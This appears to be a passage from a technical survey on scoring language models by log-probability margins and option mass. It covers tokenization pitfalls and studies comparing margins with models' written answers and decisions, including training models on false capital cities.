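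The correction is still in use. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, applies it to three benchmarks, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) also uses it, with "Answer:" as the neutral text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared four scoring methods on small models trained on the same knowledge in English and in Spanish. On ARC-Easy, the correction gave the lowest accuracy, 61.2% in English compared with 71.6% for totals. Accuracy was 4.4 to 8.0 points lower in Spanish, depending on the method. This gap was smallest with the correction, and it shrank much further when the models wrote their answers.

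### Choosing the false answer

The margin also depends on which false answer the researcher picks. Suppose the true answer has a probability of 0.40, three plausible errors have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and a far-fetched one has 0.001. The margin is 6.0 nats over the far-fetched error and 0.69 over the most probable one. It is −0.23 over all four errors combined, because their total probability is higher than that of the true answer. The margin over the most probable error shows whether the true answer ranks first. Adding errors to the list can lower that margin but never raise it, so it is hard to compare across questions with lists of different lengths.

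*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* drew five false answers for each question at random from the right answers to other questions, matching the type of answer and the relation where possible. The facts were about small towns, and the researchers replaced every name with an invented code. Before any training on these facts, the model preferred the right answer in 58% of pairs, which the researchers attribute to weak biases in the structure of the questions or the type of answer. Any later rise should therefore be measured from 58%, not 50%. With the real names, the margin averaged 3.87 nats per token, but the right answer did not score higher in 29% of pairs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical pair.

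### Shared first tokens and missing spaces

Evaluators often score only the first token of each answer, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token. If "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with the token "New", their first-token margin is zero, even if the model assigns one full answer a much higher probability. Scoring whole answers solves this, because the shared token adds the same amount to both totals and the margin comes from the remaining tokens.

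The shared token may be an invisible space. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on a question whose permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. When they tokenized each number on its own, two of the tokenizers put the same word-boundary marker before every number. Tokenizing the numbers as continuations of the prompt removes this error, but the end of the prompt can still produce a shared token, as it did with Phi-3.

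A missing space causes a different fault, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Canberra" with and without a leading space. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the version with the space may be much more probable, and an evaluator who scores the other version is scoring an improbable token. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon, two of the seven models, left out the final space, and a bare space was the most probable next token on 30 of 64 questions for Mistral and 35 for Falcon. Adding the space to the prompt put a digit at the scored position.

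Adding the space to each answer instead can give them all the same first token. Guo and colleagues did this with the G-Eval prompt, which asks a language model to rate a text from 1 to 5. Option mass on one Qwen3 model rose from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But on all seven models, the five ratings began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical.

The effect of spaces varies. On a reading test, three Qwen3 models chose the same answer with and without the space 96% to 98% of the time. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense in which spaces changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

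### When an interface returns only the top few tokens

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open models by log-probability but had to judge closed models by the text they wrote, because their interfaces do not return log-probabilities. Other interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens at each position, so it may be possible to calculate only a bound on the margin, not its exact value.

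Suppose the interface returns only the five most likely tokens, A has a log-probability of −0.1, the fifth token has −9.0, and B is missing. B can't be more probable than the fifth token, so the margin is at least 8.9 nats and could be far larger. If B is on the list and A is missing, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the margin. If both are missing, the list gives no limit. This can happen when the five most likely tokens all begin refusals, so a researcher who excludes questions without a margin may be excluding the ones the model would have declined to answer.

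*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted these cases separately. The study collected 64 replies from a small Qwen2.5 chat model to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, 12,672 replies in all. The interface returned five log-probabilities per token. The margin was the log-probability of the letter the model had written minus that of the most probable other letter, so it measured the model's confidence in its own choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

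For 12,344 replies, the returned list included at least two option letters. That is enough to calculate an exact margin, because any missing letter cannot be more probable than those listed. Bahuguna marked another 261 margins as lower bounds. The remaining 67 replies had no margin, 63 of them because the software could not extract an answer.

Treating a bound as an exact value would understate the margin where the model is most certain. This mattered little in this study because only 2% of the replies had bounds. Bahuguna looked at replies to 69 held-out test questions that disagreed with the model's most common answer to the same question. Their median margin was 20.52 nats without the bounds and at least 20.47 with them, so even these replies typically favoured their own letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the model had settled on an answer in the reasoning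 it wrote before the letter. A margin measured before that reasoning could be very different.

### What a paper should report

To reproduce a margin, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact version of the model and the full text it received, including template markers and any final space or line break;
- the exact answer strings, any end marker, and the tokens they become after that text;
- whether the score is a total or an average, the base of the logarithm, and any neutral text;
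- how the researchers chose the false answers, and whether the margin uses one, the strongest or their sum;
- the order of any listed options, and whether the margin is an average over several orders;
- how many log-probabilities the interface returned, and how many margins are exact, bounded or missing.

Publishing the log-probability of every answer token would let readers compute totals and averages themselves. The first version of Bahuguna's paper kept only one average per reply, so measuring any margins for the second version required a new set of replies.

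Researchers should also choose the scoring rule before they see the results. *Consistency Without Alignment* chose the neutral-context correction as its main rule in advance. *OLMES* tested several rules on 15 models and, for some benchmarks, adopted the one that gave the best scores. That may be reasonable when the aim is to get the best performance on a benchmark, but in a test of whether a model believes a particular claim, choosing the rule this way would bias the result towards finding the belief.

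## Experiments that compare the margin with what models say and do

Even when every question of scoring is settled, a positive margin does not establish that the model believes the answer. People assert what they believe, draw conclusions from it and act on it, so some researchers have measured a margin and then checked what the same model said or did.

### The case for reading a margin as belief

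The case for treating probabilities as evidence of knowledge comes mainly from linguistics. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". To test a model directly, researchers compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. To test it by prompting, they quote the same beginning and ask which word is most likely to come next. Prompting also requires the model to apply its knowledge of English to a quoted sentence and report the result.

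They gave both kinds of test to six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In one experiment, the models chose between a plausible and an implausible last word for 395 sentences, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". In others, the models judged pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. The direct test was nearly always the most accurate. The direct and prompted margins also agreed less as the prompt moved further from simple next-word prediction.

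Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They compare the probabilities to what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and the prompted answers to performance, which can fall short of competence. By the same reasoning, if a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia but assigns "Canberra" a higher probability as the next word of an unfinished sentence about the capital, the model contains the correct information and its answer didn't reflect it.

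The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, rejects this distinction for language models. A person can correct a grammatical slip with more time, but a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so Katzir counts its mistakes as failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first.

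Their study tested grammar and plausibility, so it supports a claim about factual belief only by analogy. It also provides little evidence about free text, because the prompted tests of grammar were forced choices too, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2".

### The case against

A margin compares the probabilities of two strings, and these can depend on many things besides a belief. Trott and colleagues ended some of their stories about moved objects with where the owner "thinks" the object is and others with where the owner looks for it. The models leaned more towards the object's old location after "thinks", although the owner had the same information in both versions. Human participants shifted the same way, by an amount near the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and a model can learn this from text,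 in which case the margin partly measures what the verb suggests.

Philosophers usually expect a belief to fit with the believer's other beliefs and to guide action. Someone who believes that Berlin is the capital of France will expect to find the French government there. A model that gives "Berlin" a high probability after "The capital of France is" may have learned only how to finish that sentence. Researchers have to ask several related questions to test whether the model's answers are coherent, and they need a task whose outcome depends on the answer to test whether it guides action.

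The problem also affects lie detection, because a lie detector has to compare what a model asserts with what it believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024, cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025) identify both empirical and conceptual obstacles to building one.

This standard can be too strict. People hold inconsistent beliefs and sometimes fail to act on them, so one failed task doesn't prove that a model lacks a belief. The failure is better evidence if the model can do the same task well when it hasn't been trained on the false claim.

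### Revealed beliefs and stated answers

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, found that direct probabilities are not always the better guide to what a model knows, although Hu and Levy's results might suggest that they are. They tested models on dice, coins and random choices. To measure what they call a model's revealed belief, they wrote a short text about the roll of a fair die, stopped at "The die lands on face", and read the model's probabilities for the possible numbers, rescaled to sum to 1. To get the model's stated answer, they asked a multiple-choice question, such as how likely the die is to land on 2.

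For a single die, or a choice between equally likely options, the stated answers were almost always right, but the revealed beliefs were uneven. Most models favoured the first option, such as face 1 or the letter A. Llama-3-70B preferred "Left" to "Right" even after the text had called the two equally likely. For each test, Mondal and colleagues measured the largest error in the probability of any single outcome. This error averaged between 0.06 and 0.17 for the base models on one roll of a die, and between 0.13 and 0.41 when the text mentioned an earlier roll that did not affect the new one.

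Revealed beliefs were more accurate when the text gave partial information about the result. In one test, a four-sided die had landed on an even face greater than 2, so the result had to be 4. Ten of eleven models stated a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. For nine of the eleven, no revealed probability was off by more than 0.17. The only model with the right stated answer had the largest revealed error, 0.40.

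The uneven probabilities are probably not beliefs about dice, because the model is predicting the next word of a story, and a writer who invents a die roll may not pick each number equally often. A model could represent every face as having a probability of one sixth and still predict that the writer will put "1". The rescaled results also omit the option mass.

### False capitals and a guessing game

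A stronger test is to teach a model a false fact and see whether it affects a decision. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did this with capital cities. They trained one copy of each model on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another copy on the same text with the true capitals, to control for the effects of further training. In the main comparison, each altered country had 1,000 added statements, which is far more repetition than a false claim would normally get. The training text for the two smallest models also included 465 true statements about each of these countries, and the false statements made up about 35% of that text.

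For the direct test, the researchers gave the model five unfinished sentences per country and compared the true capital with the false one. They averaged each capital's log-probabilities per token and counted the false capital as preferred if its average was higher. The logistic function rescales the difference between the two averages into a score much like the two-way share.

They then used the model's answers to play a game called Guess the Capital. Each board has eight cards, which show the true capital, the false one and six other cities. A program with fixed rules asks the model seven questions about a country, each time naming four of the cities and asking whether the capital is among them. The program does not show the model the whole board or tell it that its answers lead to a decision.

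For each question, the researchers subtract the log-probability of "false" from that of "true". They repeat this for the four cities the question left out and take the group with the higher margin as the answer. Comparing the two groups cancels any constant preference for the word "true". The program then picks the card that best fits all seven answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the program can correct one wrong answer.

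Every number in this table is a percentage, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | False capital wins direct test | False card in game, true training | False card in game, false training | Right card in game, true training | Right card in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
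| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

After false training, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of the direct comparisons, but the program picked it on only 2.7% to 21.3% of the boards. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after true training.

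The models may have believed the false capitals but answered the questions too poorly to show it. This could partly explain the results for the smallest model, which led the program to the right card on only 56.5% of boards after true training. It doesn't explain the results for Qwen3.5-9B well, since that model reached 99.4%. After false training, Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false capital in almost every direct comparison, but its answers led to the true capital on 96.1% of boards. It seems to have learned to complete a kind of sentence without losing the older fact.

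Tests with the smallest model help to show where the gap arises. The false capital won 100% of comparisons with the true one and 94.5% when the researchers scored all eight capitals, so adding rivals made little difference. When a single question separated the two capitals, the model's answer favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. Error correction lowers the rate further. If the answers to the four questions that separate the two cards were independent, at least three would favour the false capital on about 21% of boards, close to the 21.3% in the game, although ties and other cards also affect the result.

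Training on false facts did more harm than the rise in choices of the false card suggests. Gemma's share of correct choices fell by 26.4 points, while its share of false-card choices rose by only 10.3. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match may be a third card, so a false fact can lead to a wrong choice other than the false card.

The game has the same blind spot as the direct test, because its answers also come from comparing two fixed words.

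### Facts that passed the direct test

With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the true capital still won the direct test in 15 of 33 cases for each of the two smallest models. These facts would pass an audit, but they accounted for many of the boards on which false training changed a right choice to the false one: 26 of 63 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained copies of the same model differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

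In the smaller model, the margin of the false capital over the true one rose from −18.4 to −0.15 nats per token for the facts that passed, and from −16.4 to +0.30 for those that failed. The two groups moved almost equally far but ended on opposite sides of zero. On the rescaled score, the false capital had about 46% in the first group and 57% in the second. An auditor who recorded only which answer won would treat the two groups as opposites and miss the shift of more than 18 nats per token in the facts that passed.

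Facts that passed and facts that failed also had similar effects on the game. False training turned right choices into false ones on 6.1% of boards for facts that passed and 6.6% for facts that failed, after subtracting the normal disagreement between truthfully trained copies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +5.0 percentage points, so the pass or fail result could still carry some information.

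In a second experiment, training on true statements restored the results on the direct test but not the decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text in which false statements had replaced all the true ones, then trained it on the true statements. The model again favored the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of the comparisons, but the program picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. A model trained on the same true statements without the earlier false training reached 88.4%.

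The corrected model had apparently lost the ability to answer the questions. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and 49.0% of those for which it was wrong, so its answers carried almost no information. The results don't show that it secretly believed the false capitals, because the program picked them on only 25 of 825 boards. The loss was much smaller when the false training had kept the true statements alongside the false ones. The experiment had three runs on one model.

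### What the same models wrote

In another test, Tian and Rizoiu compared the direct score with generated text. They trained one copy each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 128 false statements for each of 12 countries. The true capital scored higher than the false one in ten of Llama's 17 false assertions, five of Gemma's and one of Qwen's. No model asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher.

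This mismatch can occur because a model may write "The capital of France is" before it names a city. Those extra words can change which city is more probable, especially if they match the false sentences from training.

The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than the mismatch itself. Each model had only one training run, and the researchers wrote the rule for recognising assertions after reading the replies. The rule also greatly affects the count. Llama gave the false capital for 1 of the 12 countries if only a bare city name counts, but for 6 if a full sentence also counts. When the prompt asked for a factual sentence, the number rose to 11.

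The researchers used six labels for other generated answers: truth, trained falsehood, conflicting assertions, abstention, other answer and invalid response. Two people labelled 660 answers from the heavily trained models and agreed on 656. The appendix reports this agreement but not the number of abstentions. Readers could count them in the supplementary files, which include every answer and its label. The comparison between the direct test and the game therefore does not show how often these models would have declined to name a capital.

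Writing out the false fact first can also change the rest of a model's answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked three falsely trained copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When told to name the capital first, the copies gave the currency or continent of the false city in 63 of 231 answers. When told to give only the answer, they did so once. One copy answered with the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, but wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro" when asked to name the capital first. A model can answer "peso" from what it learned about Chile without using the capital, so the short answer doesn't show that it rejects the false capital.

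The choice of answers also limits which falsehoods a margin can detect. In a case study, the researchers trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed more than 180 arson arrests. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires. The trained model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. A margin between "183" and "24" would test the number, but the model often repeated the story with a different number.

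### Thirty-one politically sensitive facts

Tian and Rizoiu put false facts into their models, so they knew what had changed. It is harder to interpret a low margin in a model whose training the researcher did not control. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, measured 31 facts that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, including facts about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. The model was Qwen3-8B-Base. For each fact, Sanchez added up the log-probabilities of a true sentence and subtracted the total for the most probable false one. The facts fall into four levels of intensity:

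| Level | Facts | True sentence wins | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 (89%) | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 (22%) | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 (38%) | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 (20%) | −6.18 |

Sanchez interprets the pattern as the model suppressing knowledge when the framing becomes more intense. The means are less precise than they look. The individual margins in the appendix average +3.51 for the neutral facts and −6.51 for the provocative ones, which doesn't match the table. The margins for the five provocative facts also range from −17.56 to +2.11, and without the lowest, which concerns Tiananmen, their mean would be about −3.7.

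The larger problem is that the levels contain different facts. The neutral Tiananmen item says that the government used military force against protesters in 1989, and the margin favors its true sentence by 17.96 nats. The provocative item says that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre, and the margin favors its false sentence by 17.56 nats. The false sentences differ too. A model could have learned more about the use of force than about the later censorship, or it could assign one sentence a lower probability because the wording is unusual. Isolating the effect of framing would require keeping the true and false sentences fixed and changing only the text before them.

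A model with no preference would also fail most of these tests. Each Tiananmen item has one true sentence and three false ones, so if all four were equally likely to rank first, the true one would do so 25% of the time. Across the three higher levels, the true sentence ranked first in 6 of 22 cases, or 27%, which is close to chance if the other items also have three false sentences. Some of the individual margins are large, but large margins are common in comparisons between whole sentences.

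Length may also matter, because Sanchez used summed scores. The true sentence in the provocative Tiananmen item has 15 words, and its false alternatives have 12, 13 and 15. Length can't explain the whole pattern, since the neutral Tiananmen sentence scores highest even though two of its three alternatives are several words shorter. But part of a margin may reflect the sentences' wording.

The word "suppressed" also implies that something has lowered the probability of an answer the model already had. Sanchez attributes this to alignment training, which developers use to shape how a model answers people. These margins come from a base model, which has not had that training, so they are poor evidence for that explanation. The preference may simply reflect the model's training text. Sanchez also cites Frank (2026), who found that sensitive content is easy to detect in models' internal activations,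 but a model can recognise a subject as sensitive without knowing a particular fact about it. Showing suppression, like showing withholding, would require a second condition in which the same model gives the fact.

Even a reliable margin would miss deflections, which are a common kind of reply. When Sanchez asked the chat version of a larger Qwen3 model about Tiananmen, it described the details as "complex and sensitive" and referred the reader to historical sources. That reply matches neither the true sentence nor any of the false ones that the margin compares. Sanchez acknowledges that the margin is only a proxy and that a preference for the right answer doesn't guarantee that a deployed model would give it.

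### What a margin predicts about assertion and action

A large change in the margin is good evidence that training has affected a fact. In all eight of Tian and Rizoiu's models, false training made the false capital win nearly every direct comparison and raised the number of false choices in the game. The margin was much less useful for predicting how often a particular false fact would affect decisions. For each of 12 combinations of model, amount of false training and run, the researchers ranked 11 countries by their margins and by how many right choices had turned into false ones. The rank correlation ranged from −0.63 to +0.77, whereas a reliable predictor's would have stayed well above zero. Eleven countries are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the results give no reason to use the margin to predict decisions.

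One reason the margin fails to predict what a model will write is that the false answer can gain much probability and still be unlikely. In a run with 999 false statements spread over all the altered countries, the probability of the false capital's first token rose from 0.66% to 12.79% in the smaller Qwen model and from 0.005% to 13.53% in the larger one, which are log-probability increases of about 3 and 8 nats. Neither model wrote a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts.

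The model may also write something that is none of the listed answers. Tian and Rizoiu gave a truthfully trained Gemma the correct capital in the prompt and asked it to choose between A and B. The correct letter had the higher probability on all 192 boards, but Gemma wrote it as a valid answer on only 109. Many of the invalid replies to this kind of prompt repeated a passage from the training text. Gemma would have had a perfect score on the margins alone, so the researchers had to let it write its replies and count those that were neither A nor B.

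## Measurements of the probability outside the two answers

Tian and Rizoiu found Gemma's invalid replies by reading text it generated. Option mass, the total probability of the listed answers, can indicate the same problem without generating any text. If option mass is low at the scored position, the model will probably begin its reply with something other than a listed answer. In several chat models, option mass is close to zero on prompts where the rescaled scores look normal.

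### How to measure option mass

The quickest method is to add up the probabilities of the answers' first tokens, which takes one run of the model. Guo and colleagues use this sum, and it is an upper limit on the probability of the full answers. Suppose that "10" is a permitted answer and that the tokenizer splits it into "1" and "0". Then

P("10") = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so "10" is at most as probable as "1". If "1" has a probability of 0.30 and the model follows it with "0" half the time, "10" has a probability of 0.15. The other 0.15 belongs to replies such as "15" or "1 in 3". The same limit holds for a list of answers if none of them is the beginning of another. A tiny first-token mass therefore means that the full answers are improbable, but a large one doesn't show that the model would complete them.

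When several answers share a first token, its probability should be counted only once. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, five numbers began with the same space token. Adding its probability five times gave a median total of 4.985, which is impossible for a probability, while counting it once gave 0.997.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the total probability of complete answers instead. Ansari prompted the model to reply with only a random whole number between 1 and some limit. For each number, Ansari took the versions with and without a leading space, multiplied the probability of each by the probability that the model would then stop, and added the results. The total slightly understates the probability of writing a number because Ansari left out alternative spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" when the tokenizer has a single token for 17.

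To check the calculation, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from a small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a limit of 30. The calculated option mass was 15.0%, and 14.4% of the sampled replies were just a number in the range. After rescaling, 15 was the most likely number, with 58% of the probability, but its calculated probability of being the whole reply was only about 9% (58% of 15.0%).

Models that reason before they answer are an extreme case. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B opened its reply with the marker for a reasoning block 99.965% of the time, and the numbers had a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ansari switched reasoning off for the main results, so those results may not describe how the model behaves with it on.

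Commercial interfaces limit this kind of measurement too. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, but log-probabilities were unavailable for Claude 3.5 and several other models. A list of 20 often bounds the option mass more tightly than it bounds the margin. If A has a probability of 0.30, B is not on the list and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, the option mass lies between 0.300 and 0.301, but the margin could be anything above 5.7 nats.

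### A forecast scored at the wrong position

Guo and colleagues studied a task in which low option mass was unrelated to refusal. One model writes a short note about a passage, and a reader model answers a multiple-choice question using only the note. A forecasting model then uses the note and the question to predict how many out of 100 such readers would answer correctly. The allowed replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

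In the prompt, the request for a forecast follows the full exam question, which ends with an instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one example, where the note gives the right answer, A, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability that rounds to 1. The five permitted numbers had a combined first-token probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the researchers let the model write, it produced "A", followed by "50" on the next line.

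An answer letter was the most probable token on 118 of 120 such prompts, and a permitted number never was. The median option mass was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so on a typical prompt the model would start its reply with a permitted number about once in 700 trillion replies. Half of the notes were about an unrelated passage and gave no answer to copy, but a letter was still the most probable token on 58 of those 60 prompts.

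The scoring program returned a forecast anyway. It takes an average of the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

forecast = sum of [(number / 100) × P(number)] / sum of P(number)

Dividing all five probabilities by a quadrillion would leave this forecast unchanged, as it would the two-way share.

The quoted instruction was the main cause. When Guo and colleagues deleted it, none of the three Qwen3 models they tested (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) put an answer letter first on any of 64 questions. Starting the reply with the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" also worked, raising the median option mass from below one half to above it on all nine chat models tested, although Falcon only reached 0.53.

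The wording of the request matters a good deal. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the letter instruction was for the readers, the median stayed below one half on all eight models they tested. With a second clarifying sentence, it was still below one half on five. They also had a language model write two new prompts from a description of the task, without telling it about the problem. With those prompts, the models no longer answered the quoted question first, but three of the eight medians were still low for each prompt, for reasons such as a missing space. The failure is easy to cause by accident, but these results don't show how common it is in other evaluations.

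### Did the forecasts contain any information?

Guo and colleagues used 240 passages to test whether the rescaled forecasts were useful. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each passage the reader got right is paired with each passage it got wrong, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the passage it got right has the higher forecast, counting a tie as half.

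For Qwen3-4B, the reader was right on 160 passages and wrong on 80, which makes 12,800 pairs of one right and one wrong passage. The original forecasts put about 6,350 of these pairs in the right order, compared with about 8,040 with the answer stem.

Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.493 at the original position (95% interval 0.439 to 0.546), so the forecasts were no better than chance. The stem raised the AUC to 0.615 (0.560 to 0.669). The improvement was clear for the average but not for the largest model alone.

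An AUC of 0.615 is still weak, and the forecasts were poor as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the reader was right, 0 if not), so lower is better. With the stem, the score fell from 0.475 to 0.254, but forecasting 0.5 for every passage would have scored 0.250.

Option mass did not measure how good the forecasts were. Deleting the quoted instruction and adding the stem each raised the median mass above 0.999 on the three Qwen3 models, but their average AUC was 0.565 with the deletion and 0.616 with the stem. The numbers that the models wrote were less accurate than the rescaled scores after the stem, with an average AUC of 0.536 compared with 0.613 across these models and Llama-3-8B. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its numbers could barely rank them.

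### A useful score from two improbable words

A score can be informative even when the model is about to write something else, as Guo and colleagues found when they tested whether models can judge their own answers. They used a method from lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how certain a language model is of its answers. The model is given a question with its own answer and asked whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The score is the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

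On most of 500 MMLU questions, the Qwen3 models' most probable token at that position was a letter answering the quoted question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no lettered answers, it was usually the beginning of "(A)" or "(B)", the prompt's own labels. "True" and "False" had almost no probability on both datasets, and their combined probability on TriviaQA had a median of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸.

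Guo and colleagues then measured how well different scores ranked the models' right answers above their wrong ones. These are average AUCs for the three Qwen3 models:

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| "True" alone | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", rescaled | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" against "B", rescaled, after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The probability of "True" alone was useless on average, but its share of the two labels' combined probability at the same position was informative. On TriviaQA, this share was about as good as the score measured after an answer stem, where nearly all the probability was on the two labels.

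Rescaling helped because the option mass was misleading. The log-probability of "True" is the log of the option mass plus the log of the two-way share, so changes in the mass can obscure the information in the share. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B tended to have a lower option mass when its answer was right. Ranking by mass alone gave an AUC of 0.353 and ranking by share alone gave 0.674, but the probability of "True", which combines them, gave only 0.423. On TriviaQA, the same model's probability of "True" ranked right answers below wrong ones in about four pairs out of five. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern on MMLU. Its option mass tended to be higher when its answer was right, and the probability of "True" gave a slightly higher AUC than the share (0.659 against 0.618).

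The rescaled forecast was uninformative and the rescaled "True" was informative, although both came from positions with almost no option mass. This is possibly because the model on TriviaQA was already judging the answer and would have written "(A)" at the position where the library read the probability of "True". Whatever favours "(A)" may also favour "True" over "False", whereas the forecasting model was answering a different question. But this doesn't fully explain MMLU, where the models were also answering the quoted question and the share still reached 0.660.

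Ansari was stricter, discarding every result with an option mass below 10⁻⁴ and arguing that a ratio of such small numbers is meaningless. That rule would have removed typical "True" and "False" scores that turned out to be useful. It makes more sense for studying how a model distributes the numbers it actually gives, which was Ansari's question. For most of that analysis, Ansari required a mass of at least 0.10, because a distribution below that describes only a small minority of the model's replies.

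Low option mass shows that the model is about to output something else. A researcher has to compare the rescaled score with something outside the prompt to find out whether it is still informative. Guo and colleagues could do this because they had answer keys. This comparison is harder in a test of belief, since nobody has an answer key for what a model believes.

### First tokens and written answers

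Two studies from 2024 tested whether the most probable answer letter at the start of a model's reply matched the answer the model then wrote. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues. They trained a classifier to sort the written replies into the listed options, one of which was "Refused". They also counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to answer.

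The smallest Llama 2 chat model had the worst mismatch, with its first-token choice differing from its written answer on up to 66.2% of the questions. It refused up to 51.4% of them. The largest Llama 2 model had a mismatch as low as 13.3% and refused fewer than 10%. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but a good deal remained when they were excluded. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it.

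An example in the prompt could also distort the first-token result. For the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and asked for a letter first. The model's written answers were more evenly spread.

The smallest Llama 2 model also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU when it responded in text. Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters still produced a choice for each question and a score for the section.

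Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with four models:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

For Gemma, the problem was largely the letter's position, because the model usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:". Scoring the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 gave slightly steadier results, but the written answers were steadier still. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers of Gemma and both Llama 2 models changed less than their first-token choices did. Mistral normally began with a letter, and its written answers were no steadier than its first-token choices.

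These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later ones may follow an instruction to give a letter more reliably. Some still didn't in a follow-up by Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an answer letter, with and without an answer stem. The table shows four of their models on MMLU, and the last two columns are without the stem:

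| Model | Letter comes first | Letter comes first, with stem | Top token is the right letter | Right letter beats the other letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 6.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 21.6% | 65.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 8.9% | 76.4% |

Llama 3.1 would have begun with the right letter on only 6.4% of the questions. But among the four letters, the right one was the most probable on 63.1%, far above the 25% expected by chance. As with "True" and "False", comparing only the possible answers revealed knowledge at a position where the model was about to write something else. The stem made a letter much more likely to come first, though Phi-4 still opened with something else on most questions.

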